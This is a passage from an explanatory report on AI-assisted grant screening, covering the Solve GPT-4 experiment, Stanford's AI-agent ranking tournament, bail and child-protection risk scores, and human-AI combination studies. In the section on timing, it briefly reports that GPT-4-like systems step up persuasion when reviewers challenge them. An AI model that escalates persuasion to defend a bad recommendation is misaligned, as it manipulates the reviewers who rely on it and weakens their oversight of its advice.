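Solve runs competitions each year. Winners receive $10,000, access to further funding and nine months of support. More than 2,200 teams applied in 2024, and staff normally remove about half of the applications before outside judges read the rest. Two people screen each application separately and discuss it only if they disagree. They work through five questions, and a single "no" is enough to fail an application:

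1. Is it complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Does the team have at least a prototype?
3. Does the idea address the challenge?
4. Does it depend on technology?
5. Is it good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time?

Solve's screeners regard questions 2 to 4 as objective and the other two as subjective.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of 48 of the 531 applications to Solve's 2024 health challenge. The language model GPT-4 judged each criterion separately, after being shown one application that had passed in 2023 and one that had failed. It wrote out its reasoning and then gave a probability that the application met the criterion. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a fail, because Solve wanted to remove more than half of the applications. With that threshold, GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48.

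Then 228 people screened the same applications. They were 72 Solve staff, judges and affiliates, 113 business students, and 43 students and recent graduates from a leadership programme. Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order. One condition showed no recommendation, another showed GPT-4's pass or fail on each criterion, and the third added a written explanation to that recommendation. Everyone could read the whole application, with a countdown of two and a half minutes. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

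| | No recommendation | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners passed the application | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Screeners agreed with GPT-4 | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| – when GPT-4 passed it | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| – when GPT-4 failed it on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| – when GPT-4 failed it on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Without a recommendation, the screeners agreed with GPT-4 only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was about 0.14). Kappa was about 0.5 in both of the other groups, so the recommendation accounted for most of the increase. The explanation made a clear difference only when GPT-4 failed an application on subjective grounds, where it raised agreement by another 12 percentage points.

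GPT-4 was strict because the researchers had set a strict threshold, and a lenient one would presumably have raised the pass rate, so the fall in the pass rate does not show that AI makes people more critical. The countdown may also have increased the effect, since checking a recommendation properly takes time. Random assignment makes the effects on these 48 applications fairly convincing, but GPT-4 failed only 17 of them on subjective grounds, so another set might give somewhat different results.

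GPT-4's recommendations influenced experts and non-experts to a similar degree, except that when it recommended a pass and explained why, it influenced mainly the non-experts. Solve's own account of the research, by Wagh and Hanna in *The Future of Grant-Making*, says that experienced reviewers used the AI more selectively, but the experiment gives only limited support for this.

### Did the screeners choose better?

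Outside judges rated the same 48 applications, and the researchers compared the ratings of applications that screeners passed with the ratings of applications they failed. A larger gap in ratings means the screeners were better at separating applications the judges considered strong from those they considered weak.

| Gap in judges' ratings (points) | No recommendation | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and explanation |
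|---|---|---|---|
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

GPT-4's recommendation helped, and the explanation added no measurable benefit. Lane and colleagues conclude that the recommendation alone worked best, but the differences between the two AI groups are small and could be due to chance.

Later versions of the study differ on whether screeners who saw explanations did better than those who had no help. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that both AI groups did better. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version finds that only screeners who saw the recommendation alone did better, and that explanations substantially increased false rejections, meaning rejections of applications that an expert panel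 would have advanced. (Wright calls the 228 screeners "experienced evaluators", but most of them were students.) In all the versions, adding explanations did not improve on the recommendation alone, and the two later ones stress that people followed the recommendation more often when it was explained. The conference version also warns that explanations may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

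### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Automation bias does harm, and can be detected, only when the machine is wrong. A simple count of how often people agree with the machine combines those cases with the ones where it is right.

For a pass-or-fail decision, let q be the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right recommendations that reviewers follow, and b the share of wrong ones that they follow. Then

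agreement = q·a + (1 − q)·b

accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·(1 − b).

Following more wrong recommendations raises agreement and lowers accuracy by the same amount. Suppose a machine is right about 70 of 100 applications, and reviewers respond to it in one of these ways:

| What reviewers see | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
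| Recommendation alone | 60 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 75 | 75 |
| A persuasive explanation | 63 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 83 | 73 |
| An informative explanation | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 75 | 85 |

A funder that monitored only agreement would wrongly choose the persuasive explanation, which raises agreement by eight points but makes decisions slightly worse. The informative explanation makes decisions much better without changing agreement.

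How much harm automation bias does also depends on how good the machine is. If b rises, a must rise by more than (1 − q)/q times as much for accuracy to improve. That multiple is 0.43 for a machine that is right 70% of the time but only 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. GPT-4 was far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so following a current model too readily might do less harm.

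An explanation can increase b by giving people something to read instead of the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to see where people looked when an AI system suggested changes to a shift plan. When the system gave an explanation, they looked more at it and less at the plan. They did not accept more of the suggestions, however, so less checking does not always produce more agreement.

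The researcher Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* that people are more willing to examine an explanation when that is easier than doing the task themselves. This may be why explanations mattered most for Solve's subjective criteria. A screener can check the claim that a team has no prototype by looking at one answer on the form, but has to read nearly all of an application to check that it isn't worth a reviewer's time.

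When GPT-4 failed an application on objective grounds and explained why, screeners who clicked their mouse more were more likely to overrule it. But they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

Explanations can also help. In a lending experiment, Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people more often overrode an AI system's recommendation when the explanation revealed that the system penalised women or non-White borrowers, which gave them something specific to judge. In another of Chan's experiments, explanations improved accuracy when they complemented what people already knew, yet people undervalued them. But Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of doctors and laypeople in which explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

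### A test that separates persuasion from information

To measure a and b separately, a funder needs applications for which it knows the right answer, or at least has a verdict from several people who never saw the machine's recommendation. It could use old applications of this kind, so that nobody loses a grant because of a wrong recommendation. It would then randomly give some reviewers the right recommendation and others the wrong one, with or without an explanation.

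In a stricter version, the model would write one argument for passing each application and another for failing it, and each reviewer would see one of the two at random. If reviewers followed weak arguments about as often as strong ones, the explanations would be persuading them without helping them judge the applications.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people hard questions across five experiments. The researchers made sure that any AI advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and the share of correct answers from 27% to 9%, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. People's confidence nearly doubled. The results were similar whether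 people asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested.

The advice in these experiments was always wrong, so they cannot show whether AI helps on balance. But they suggest that AI advice could make reviewers less likely to say "I'm not sure", which is a useful answer in screening because it can send an application to a colleague. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, people followed the advice less and said "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

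### The tool Solve deployed

In 2025 Solve let a model decide the clearer cases instead of only giving advice. The new tool estimated each application's probability of passing and marked the application "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decided only those marked "To Review".

Solve received more than 2,900 applications that year. According to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, screening them by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each, and the tool halved this. The saving of about 95 hours is a little over two working weeks for one person. If every application takes equally long, the tool must have decided roughly half of them by itself.

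AI alone therefore turned down some applicants, as at CRANE. Unlike CRANE, Solve had spent a year testing the approach with researchers, set the tool to fail an application only when the case was clear, and then checked a sample of the results. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports these checks.

Staff audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed and agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed, which is the safer mistake in a first screening. In the other two, the tool had failed an application that staff passed. On a second look, staff decided the tool had been right about one. They judged the other a real mistake, though they did not think the application would have reached the semi-final.

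This is encouraging, but 80 applications are too few to show that false rejections are rare. If half of the sample were fails, one mistake in those 40 would be consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 13%. The audit is also convincing only if the auditors did not know the tool's decisions, because seeing a recommendation raised agreement so much in the experiment. Rechecking only the disagreements also cannot reveal mistakes that the tool and the auditors both made.

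Staff rejected most of the "To Review" applications, from 59% in the economic prosperity challenge to 73% in health. Only 3% reached the semi-final, and under 1% became finalists or winners. Solve is therefore considering stricter thresholds so that the tool would automatically reject more of these applications.

The break-even rule from the "la Caixa" section suggests caution about skipping Solve's readings, because they are cheap. If staff time costs $60 an hour, a four-minute reading costs $4. If a missed winner would have been worth $1,000 more than its replacement (a tenth of the prize), the reading pays for itself whenever the chance of finding a winner is above 0.4%. The figure of under 1% includes finalists who did not win, so it doesn't show whether the chance for these applications is above 0.4%. Reviewing the applications that staff pass adds to the cost, but most don't pass.

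The tool's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. In 53% of the applications that both the tool and staff failed, staff thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong. Most of the mistakes were about whether the idea fitted the challenge and how it used technology, two of Solve's supposedly objective criteria. Staff judged 63% of the tool's longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but Solve has not started sending them.

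Wrong reasons would matter even if every rejection were correct. An applicant given one may spend months fixing the wrong part of a project, and a reviewer shown one may dismiss a good recommendation or accept a bad one.

### Stanford's tournament

Stanford Impact Labs receives over 70 short proposals a year. Academics, practitioners and staff, most of them reading outside their own field, cut these to about 15 before subject experts get involved. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system built to help with this cut. It works in four steps:

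1. Several AI agents, each with its own task, analyse every proposal. Some review the research literature or look for similar work, while others assess the proposal from an academic's or a practitioner's point of view.
2. A final agent receives two proposals with all of their analyses, picks the stronger one and explains why.
3. The system repeats this for more than a thousand pairings.
4. A rating formula turns the results into a ranking of all the proposals, and the system writes reports on their strengths and weaknesses.

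The whole process took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

Stanford first tested the system on more than 200 applications from four earlier years. The system identified the proposals that Stanford had eventually funded about as well as the generalist reviewers had. The test favoured the reviewers in one way, because a proposal usually had to get past them to be funded. But it may also have favoured the AI system, because its literature reviews could have turned up announcements or papers from projects that had already won funding, unless Stanford blocked such material.

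In the 2025–26 round, reviewers worked as usual while the system ran separately. Stanford then showed the AI reports to its main decision makers shortly before they settled the shortlist. The reports matched many of the human assessments, influenced some borderline decisions and included points that reviewers had missed. Staff also used them to choose expert reviewers and prepare interview questions. Applicants could opt out, and people still reviewed every proposal.

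Stanford had no comparison group of decision makers working without the reports, so it is impossible to tell whether the borderline decisions improved. Its first analysis suggests that the system may rank work in some fields, or work using some methods, differently than reviewers do. Stanford acknowledges that it is hard to know whether this is bias or better judgement.

### From pairs to a ranking

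Comparing proposals in pairs forces the model to choose between them, which avoids the bunched scores of the UKRI study. Stanford used the Elo rating system from chess to turn these choices into a ranking.

Every proposal starts with the same rating. Before a match, the expected chance that a proposal wins is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is how far the opponent's rating is above its own. The winner then gains K·(1 − E) points and the loser drops by the same amount. K is a constant that controls how quickly ratings move. A win over a highly rated opponent therefore earns more than a win over a weak one.

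Here is a tournament with three proposals, starting at 1,000 points with K set to 32.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A beats B | 1,016 | 984 | 1,000 |
| After B beats C | 1,016 | 1,000.7 | 983.3 |
| After A beats C | 1,030.5 | 1,000.7 | 968.8 |

The ranking is A, B, C, which matches all three choices.

Now suppose C had won the last match. Each proposal would have one win and one loss, but the ratings would be 1,000.8 for C, 1,000.7 for B and 998.5 for A. A comes last only because it was already the favourite when it lost, so it lost more points than it had gained from its earlier win. With many matches in random order, these effects of match order mostly even out. The Bradley-Terry method used at Oak Ridge avoids them by fitting all the results at once, and would rate these three proposals equally.

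A circular result like this isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose three proposals rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on rigour of design; B, C, A on quality of partners; and C, A, B on number of people reached. If the model prefers whichever proposal is better on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking can match all of these choices. The order depends on how much the funder values rigour, partners and reach, and a rating formula hides that judgement. Stanford could count how often such circles occur and send those proposals to people for discussion.

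Pairwise ranking also gives no absolute standard. Even if all 70 proposals were poor, it would still rank one first, so a funder still needs something like Solve's question about whether an application is worth a reviewer's time.

### Before, during or after

The "la Caixa" Foundation's checkers see the flag before they read a proposal, which saves the most work but leaves no record of what they would have thought without it. Screeners in the Solve experiment could see the recommendation while they were reading. Stanford's decision makers saw the AI reports after they had the reviewers' assessments.

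Several of the Solve staff whom Lane and colleagues interviewed wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the recommendation. Designers call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can rely on the machine. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) discusses it as an alternative to just giving a recommendation, which experts tend to disregard and novices tend to trust too much. At Solve, though, recommendations swayed experts about as much as novices.

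If reviewers record their own opinions before seeing the machine's assessment, the funder can see which decisions the assessment changes. If they revise 12 of 100 decisions, and eight of the changes correct mistakes while four introduce them, the net gain is four correct decisions. But reviewers must still read every application properly, so the machine saves them no time. A reviewer who has committed to a score may also defend it against a good objection.

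Reviewers could also question the model as they read, using AI as the "sounding board" that Lane and colleagues suggest. But Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, who co-wrote a study of GPT-4 as a persuader, told MIT Sloan that such systems step up their persuasion when people challenge them. A reviewer who raises a sound objection might then receive a more convincing defence of a bad recommendation. Giving reviewers the best case for each side, without a recommendation, would at least make them choose between the arguments.

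The Solve experiment varied the explanation but not when reviewers saw the machine's assessment, and Stanford tried only one order, so neither shows how much the order matters. It is also unclear how much it matters for judges and child protection workers, who usually see a risk score before deciding whether to override it.

Timing also affects how often people deliberate. Solve's two screeners discuss an application only if they disagree. If we assume that the applications in each group are alike, the experiment's figures imply that two screeners without AI would disagree on 48% of the applications that GPT-4 failed on objective grounds. If both saw the recommendation and explanation, this would fall to about 33%, so they would discuss fewer of these applications. On subjective failures, disagreement would rise from about 36% to 49%, because GPT-4's assessment persuades only some screeners.

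Solve could show the recommendation to only one of the two screeners, chosen at random. This would keep one independent judgement of every application without extra reading, and disagreements would still lead to a discussion. Solve could also measure how much the recommendation influenced screeners by comparing, over a whole round, the decisions of those who saw it with the decisions of those who didn't.

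## Bail and child protection: when a person with a risk score does better than either alone

Solve could check its screeners only against other people's opinions of the same applications. Bail judges and child protection workers also see a machine's assessment before they decide, but court and hospital records later show what happened in many of their cases. Researchers can therefore test whether people improve on a score when they override it.

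Child protection is quite close to grant-making, though neither it nor bail involves handing out money. An agency receives more reports of abuse than it can investigate, and staff have to choose among them quickly, from incomplete files.

### Nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict what defendants would do if released, and simulated letting it decide. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and the model could do this while reducing racial disparities.

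To get these figures, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date or get arrested again. A model would also release 80, but only 70 of them are the same people. The judge jailed the other ten, so we don't know what they would have done if released. If nine of the shared 70 missed court or were rearrested, the model's total would be between nine and 19. The judge's 12 falls inside that range, so the data don't show which did better.

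The judge may have jailed the ten for a reason that is not in the data, such as a threat to a witness. If so, they were more dangerous than released defendants with the same risk score, and assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike makes the model look better than it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues relied partly on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and hypothetically jail the ten with the highest risk scores. That leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judge, and all their outcomes are known because the lenient judge released them.

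Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this idea to judges who already had an algorithm's recommendation. For each possible cut-off score, they took the defendants at or below it and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are missing, to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone at or below that cut-off. They didn't have to extend the line far, because some judges already released nearly everyone with a low score.

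They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who prefers to release more people doesn't look less accurate. Without the random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

### Overrides by 62 bail judges

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there lets judges consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so it is unusually clear what they should predict. Judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges. They usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

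Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the bail judges in their study did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and that 69% did worse than choosing at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

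The claim about random choice is less secure than the rest. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, while the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the people they jailed would have had a rate of about 9% if released, lower than the rate among those they let go. But the estimate for all defendants has a standard error of one percentage point, so the rate for the jailed group could have been as high as 20%.

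Whether any judges beat the algorithm is also uncertain. The 90% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the share who do could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. The study does establish that some judges are consistently better than others. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in one half predicted performance in the other.

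The results barely changed when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crimes, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, which weakens the defence that the judges cared about something other than total misconduct. The more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode about as often as the others and had similar experience, politics and demographics. The only difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

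The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions using only the facts that both the judges and the algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. In the lens model equation from the section on graduate admissions, the better judges had a positive C, meaning that their departures from a formula carried valid information. Dawes and colleagues had thought this almost never happened, and for most of these judges it didn't.

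The worse judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to warning signs that officials had noted in the report. They also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, jailing more low-risk defendants in other cases without any detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they put more importance than the better judges on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

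Angelova and colleagues could not measure individual judges precisely enough to identify the 10%, so their better group contains every judge whose chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some of these judges were probably worse than the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the result as only suggestive because there were just 62 judges.

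These judges averaged about 610 cases each, which was too few for a court to reliably identify the best ones and let only them override the algorithm. A grant reviewer who reads ten proposals a year would need 61 years to reach that number. Funders are therefore unlikely to learn which reviewers to trust with overrides, though they could learn whether overrides as a whole do better than the scores they replace.

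Judges also have reasons other than accuracy for following a recommendation. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges saw recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that judges feel safer making a risky decision if they can point to an algorithm's recommendation. A programme officer who has to explain a failed grant may feel the same way, in which case a low override rate would be poor evidence that staff think the scores are right.

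### Rejected projects raise the same problem

Research funders face the same gap when they test a model against a panel. If each picks ten of 100 applications and six are the same, the model's other four picks go unfunded, so there are no results to judge them by.

The remedy used for bail would mostly fail for grants. Bail judges release about 83% of defendants, so the trend line needs only a short extension to reach 100%. A funder that accepts 10% of applications would have to extend the line across the other 90% and assume that the pattern among the best applications holds for all the rest. The remedy also requires that applications be randomly assigned to panels that differ in how much they fund, but most funders assign applications by subject and fix the budget.

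Funding a few low-scoring applications doesn't help much either if somebody chooses them. The NIH grants that staff funded out of order did better than expected from their scores, but staff presumably chose them because they saw promise in them, so their success is weak evidence about other applications with similar scores. Only a random choice, such as a partial lottery, avoids this problem.

Funders also cannot observe what the successful teams would have done without the money. A randomised trial can estimate the effect of the money on groups of projects, though not on single projects. Child protection researchers have run a randomised trial with a risk score.

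### A risk score in a team meeting

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, worked with a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to discuss new reports of abuse or neglect. The teams send an investigator to about 30% of the families. Like a grant panel, they discuss each case and must agree on a decision, but they have only minutes for each one.

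The decision aid was a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the family's past contact with social services. It predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model did not use the new allegation. Someone read the allegation aloud, someone looked up the score, and the team then discussed the case until everyone agreed.

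For 17 months, the system showed the score for a random selection of households and hid it for the rest. The trial included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to see what happened to them. These records cover children whether or not the county investigated, so no child's outcome was missing because of the team's decision.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
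|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injury, per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Combined index of harm | average set to 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

All six types of hospital visit in the index fell, which is encouraging, but none of the six results was significant on its own at the usual 5% level. Grimon and Mills chose the six types before the trial, but not the way of combining them or the test of the worst 1%. The trial is good evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit is still very uncertain.

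Surprisingly, the risk score helped the teams choose better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall or send more investigators to children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children the teams decided not to visit had fewer hospital visits related to harm afterwards.

The teams' notes suggest an explanation. When the score was available, teams wrote more about who had custody and about what was new compared with the past. Workers could already look up nearly everything in the score, but doing so took time, and having a single number may have freed them to think about the allegation. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion took at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any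 reminder of a family's history would have worked as well as the score.

The workers may also have been able to add to the score because it predicted only how much danger a child was in, and the county also needed to know whether a visit would help. Many high-scoring children already had open cases, and another investigation might have added little. The same difference between need and benefit matters in the Los Angeles homelessness programme.

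### Did the teams beat the score alone?

Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the tool did better than either people or the algorithm alone. The trial compared people with and without the tool, but the comparison with the algorithm alone comes from a calculation, because the law did not allow the county to let a score decide. For instance, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and so gets a low score.

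For the calculation, the researchers imagined investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. If workers had visited a child the algorithm would have skipped, the researchers assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm. If the algorithm would have selected a child the workers had skipped, they tried a range of values for the benefit of a visit. These assumptions give the algorithm the best result it could plausibly have achieved. Teams with the score still did slightly better unless visits have very large benefits, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

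This is reasonable evidence that the people added something, but weaker evidence that people add something to algorithms in general, because this algorithm predicted foster care and Grimon and Mills judged it by hospital visits. A model that predicted hospital visits and used the text of the allegation might have been harder to beat.

They suggest that keeping some information from the algorithm may be essential, because workers then know which information only they have. That may be good advice when the law requires people to decide. Otherwise, the obvious alternative is to give the model all the information and check whether people still improve on it. An LLM can now read an allegation or a grant proposal, so people can no longer assume that only they have read it.

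The trial also doesn't show whether deliberation helped, because every team deliberated, with or without the score, and no workers decided alone. The score did not reduce harm measurably more in larger teams.

Black children with low scores had been much more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children. This gap largely closed when teams could see the score, though the trial included only 170 Black children. Differences in harm between richer and poorer children, and between other groups, also seemed to shrink, but not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier version of the paper had reported that result as highly significant because of a software problem.

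A second trial had a similar result. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to a score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, little change for the rest, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. The staff acted on the score more directly than the Colorado teams did. Later reports are a less reliable measure than hospital visits because they depend on who is watching the family, and they did not fall significantly in Colorado.

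### When the score was wrong

Neither trial tested what happens when a score is wrong, but Allegheny County in Pennsylvania did so by accident. Its hotline workers see a score from 1 to 20 based on county records, and a "mandatory" label appears when the predicted risk of foster care is 18 or more. Workers need a supervisor's approval to leave a mandatory case alone. For some time after the tool's launch in 2016, a fault made the software read some records as zeros, so workers saw wrong scores.

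De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the correct scores. Workers had investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases shown as 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case or offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second, so the workers seem to have been right to investigate the first group more often.

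The workers may not have noticed any errors. They could see the original records and had heard the call, so a family whose score was too low would have looked worrying for the same reasons that its correct score was high. That is still a useful safeguard, but the workers followed most of the mistaken mandatory labels and showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

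De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers kept access to the raw records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. Staff who start with the tool may never develop the habit of reading the file. A funder that shows its reviewers only a summary and a score would remove the access to raw records that let these workers compensate for a fault.

### When a second opinion deserves any weight

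The Colorado teams had information the score lacked, while most of the bail judges seem to have added noise. Simple algebra shows why this difference matters.

Suppose a person and a model both estimate the same thing, such as how good a project will turn out to be. Their errors average zero. Let a be the typical size (standard deviation) of the better one's errors and b that of the weaker one's, and let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors. If a funder gives the weaker one a weight of w and the better one 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

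V = (1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·b.

With w at zero, the funder ignores the weaker one and V is a². The question is whether V falls or rises as w moves up from zero. Its slope there is

2a(r·b − a),

which is negative only if r·b is less than a. Plotted against w, V is a U-shaped curve, so if it doesn't fall at the start it never falls later. The weaker one therefore deserves a positive weight only if

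r < a/b.

When this holds, the best weight is w = a(a − r·b)/(a² + b² − 2r·a·b).

For example, if a model's project scores out of 100 are typically off by 10 points and a reviewer's by 15, the limit a/b is 10/15, or about 0.67.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight for the reviewer | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 9.3 | 10.2 |
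| 0.6 | 7% | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | none | 10.0 | 11.9 |

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still clearly help if the two make independent errors. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, a simple average is less accurate than the model alone, even though the best weighted average would give the reviewer almost a quarter of the weight. Equal weighting is safe when the judgments being combined are about equally accurate, and becomes risky as the gap in accuracy widens.

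The condition also explains how a fairly accurate judge can add nothing to the combination. Suppose a judge starts from the model's estimate and adjusts it for irrelevant reasons. The judge's error is then the model's error plus some noise, so r is exactly a/b, whatever the amount of noise. The judge should get no weight, because all of the judge's accuracy came from the model.

When people see the machine's answer first, automation bias raises the correlation (r) between their errors and the machine's. Their second opinion then loses value, even if it becomes more accurate. In Colorado, by contrast, the model used only information about the past and the workers concentrated on the present, so their mistakes probably had less in common.

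Funders can't infer r from the agreement between a model's scores and reviewers' scores. Low agreement could mean that the two make different mistakes, or that one of them is very inaccurate. To measure r, funders need outcomes, or at least a much more reliable verdict than either gives.

### The average experiment

A person who knew when to trust the machine could combine human and machine judgments better than a fixed weight does, but experiments suggest that people often don't know. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and expressed each difference in standard deviations.

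| Combination compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| – when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| – when AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| – in tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |

People usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Complementarity, where the combination beats both, was not the usual result.

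The main exception was when people were better than the AI to begin with. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person had the final say, so a person who was worse than the AI could overrule its good decisions.

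The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is unlikely to be. For a funder, choosing applications is a decision, while drafting feedback to applicants is closer to a creative task.

The average is a baseline, and particular cases differ enormously from it. It also slightly understates how well combinations of people and AI do, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared each combination with whichever of the two had done better alone in the same experiment, and some of those winners were partly lucky. Someone setting up a real system has to guess in advance which will be better. Where the law or the funder's rules require a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and people using AI usually do better than people without it.

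Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers now run an update on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

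More capable AI has therefore not made combinations work better on this measure. If anything, we would expect it to make them work worse, because a better model more often outperforms the person, and a person with the final say does most harm when the AI is stronger. The update is limited in that the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, and studies that test the AI alone may not be typical.

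Explanations from the AI made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis, much as in the Solve experiment. In the update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the studies with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

### Sending each case to whoever is better at it

In most of these experiments, the person and the machine both worked on the whole task, but the task can also be divided between them. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts, but this was an exploratory comparison between studies. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had set in advance who would do which part. On average, the combination in those three did 0.22 standard deviations better than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better, and this gain could be due to chance.

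A funder can also divide cases between a model and people. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two methods from computer science. In "learning to defer", a model either decides a case or passes it to a person, depending on which is likely to be more accurate. The other method divides medical cases between automatic diagnosis and doctors, and it was more accurate than either alone.

Suppose a funding call has 60 routine applications and 40 unusual ones. The model decides 90% of the routine ones and 55% of the unusual ones correctly, while reviewers get 80% and 75% right.

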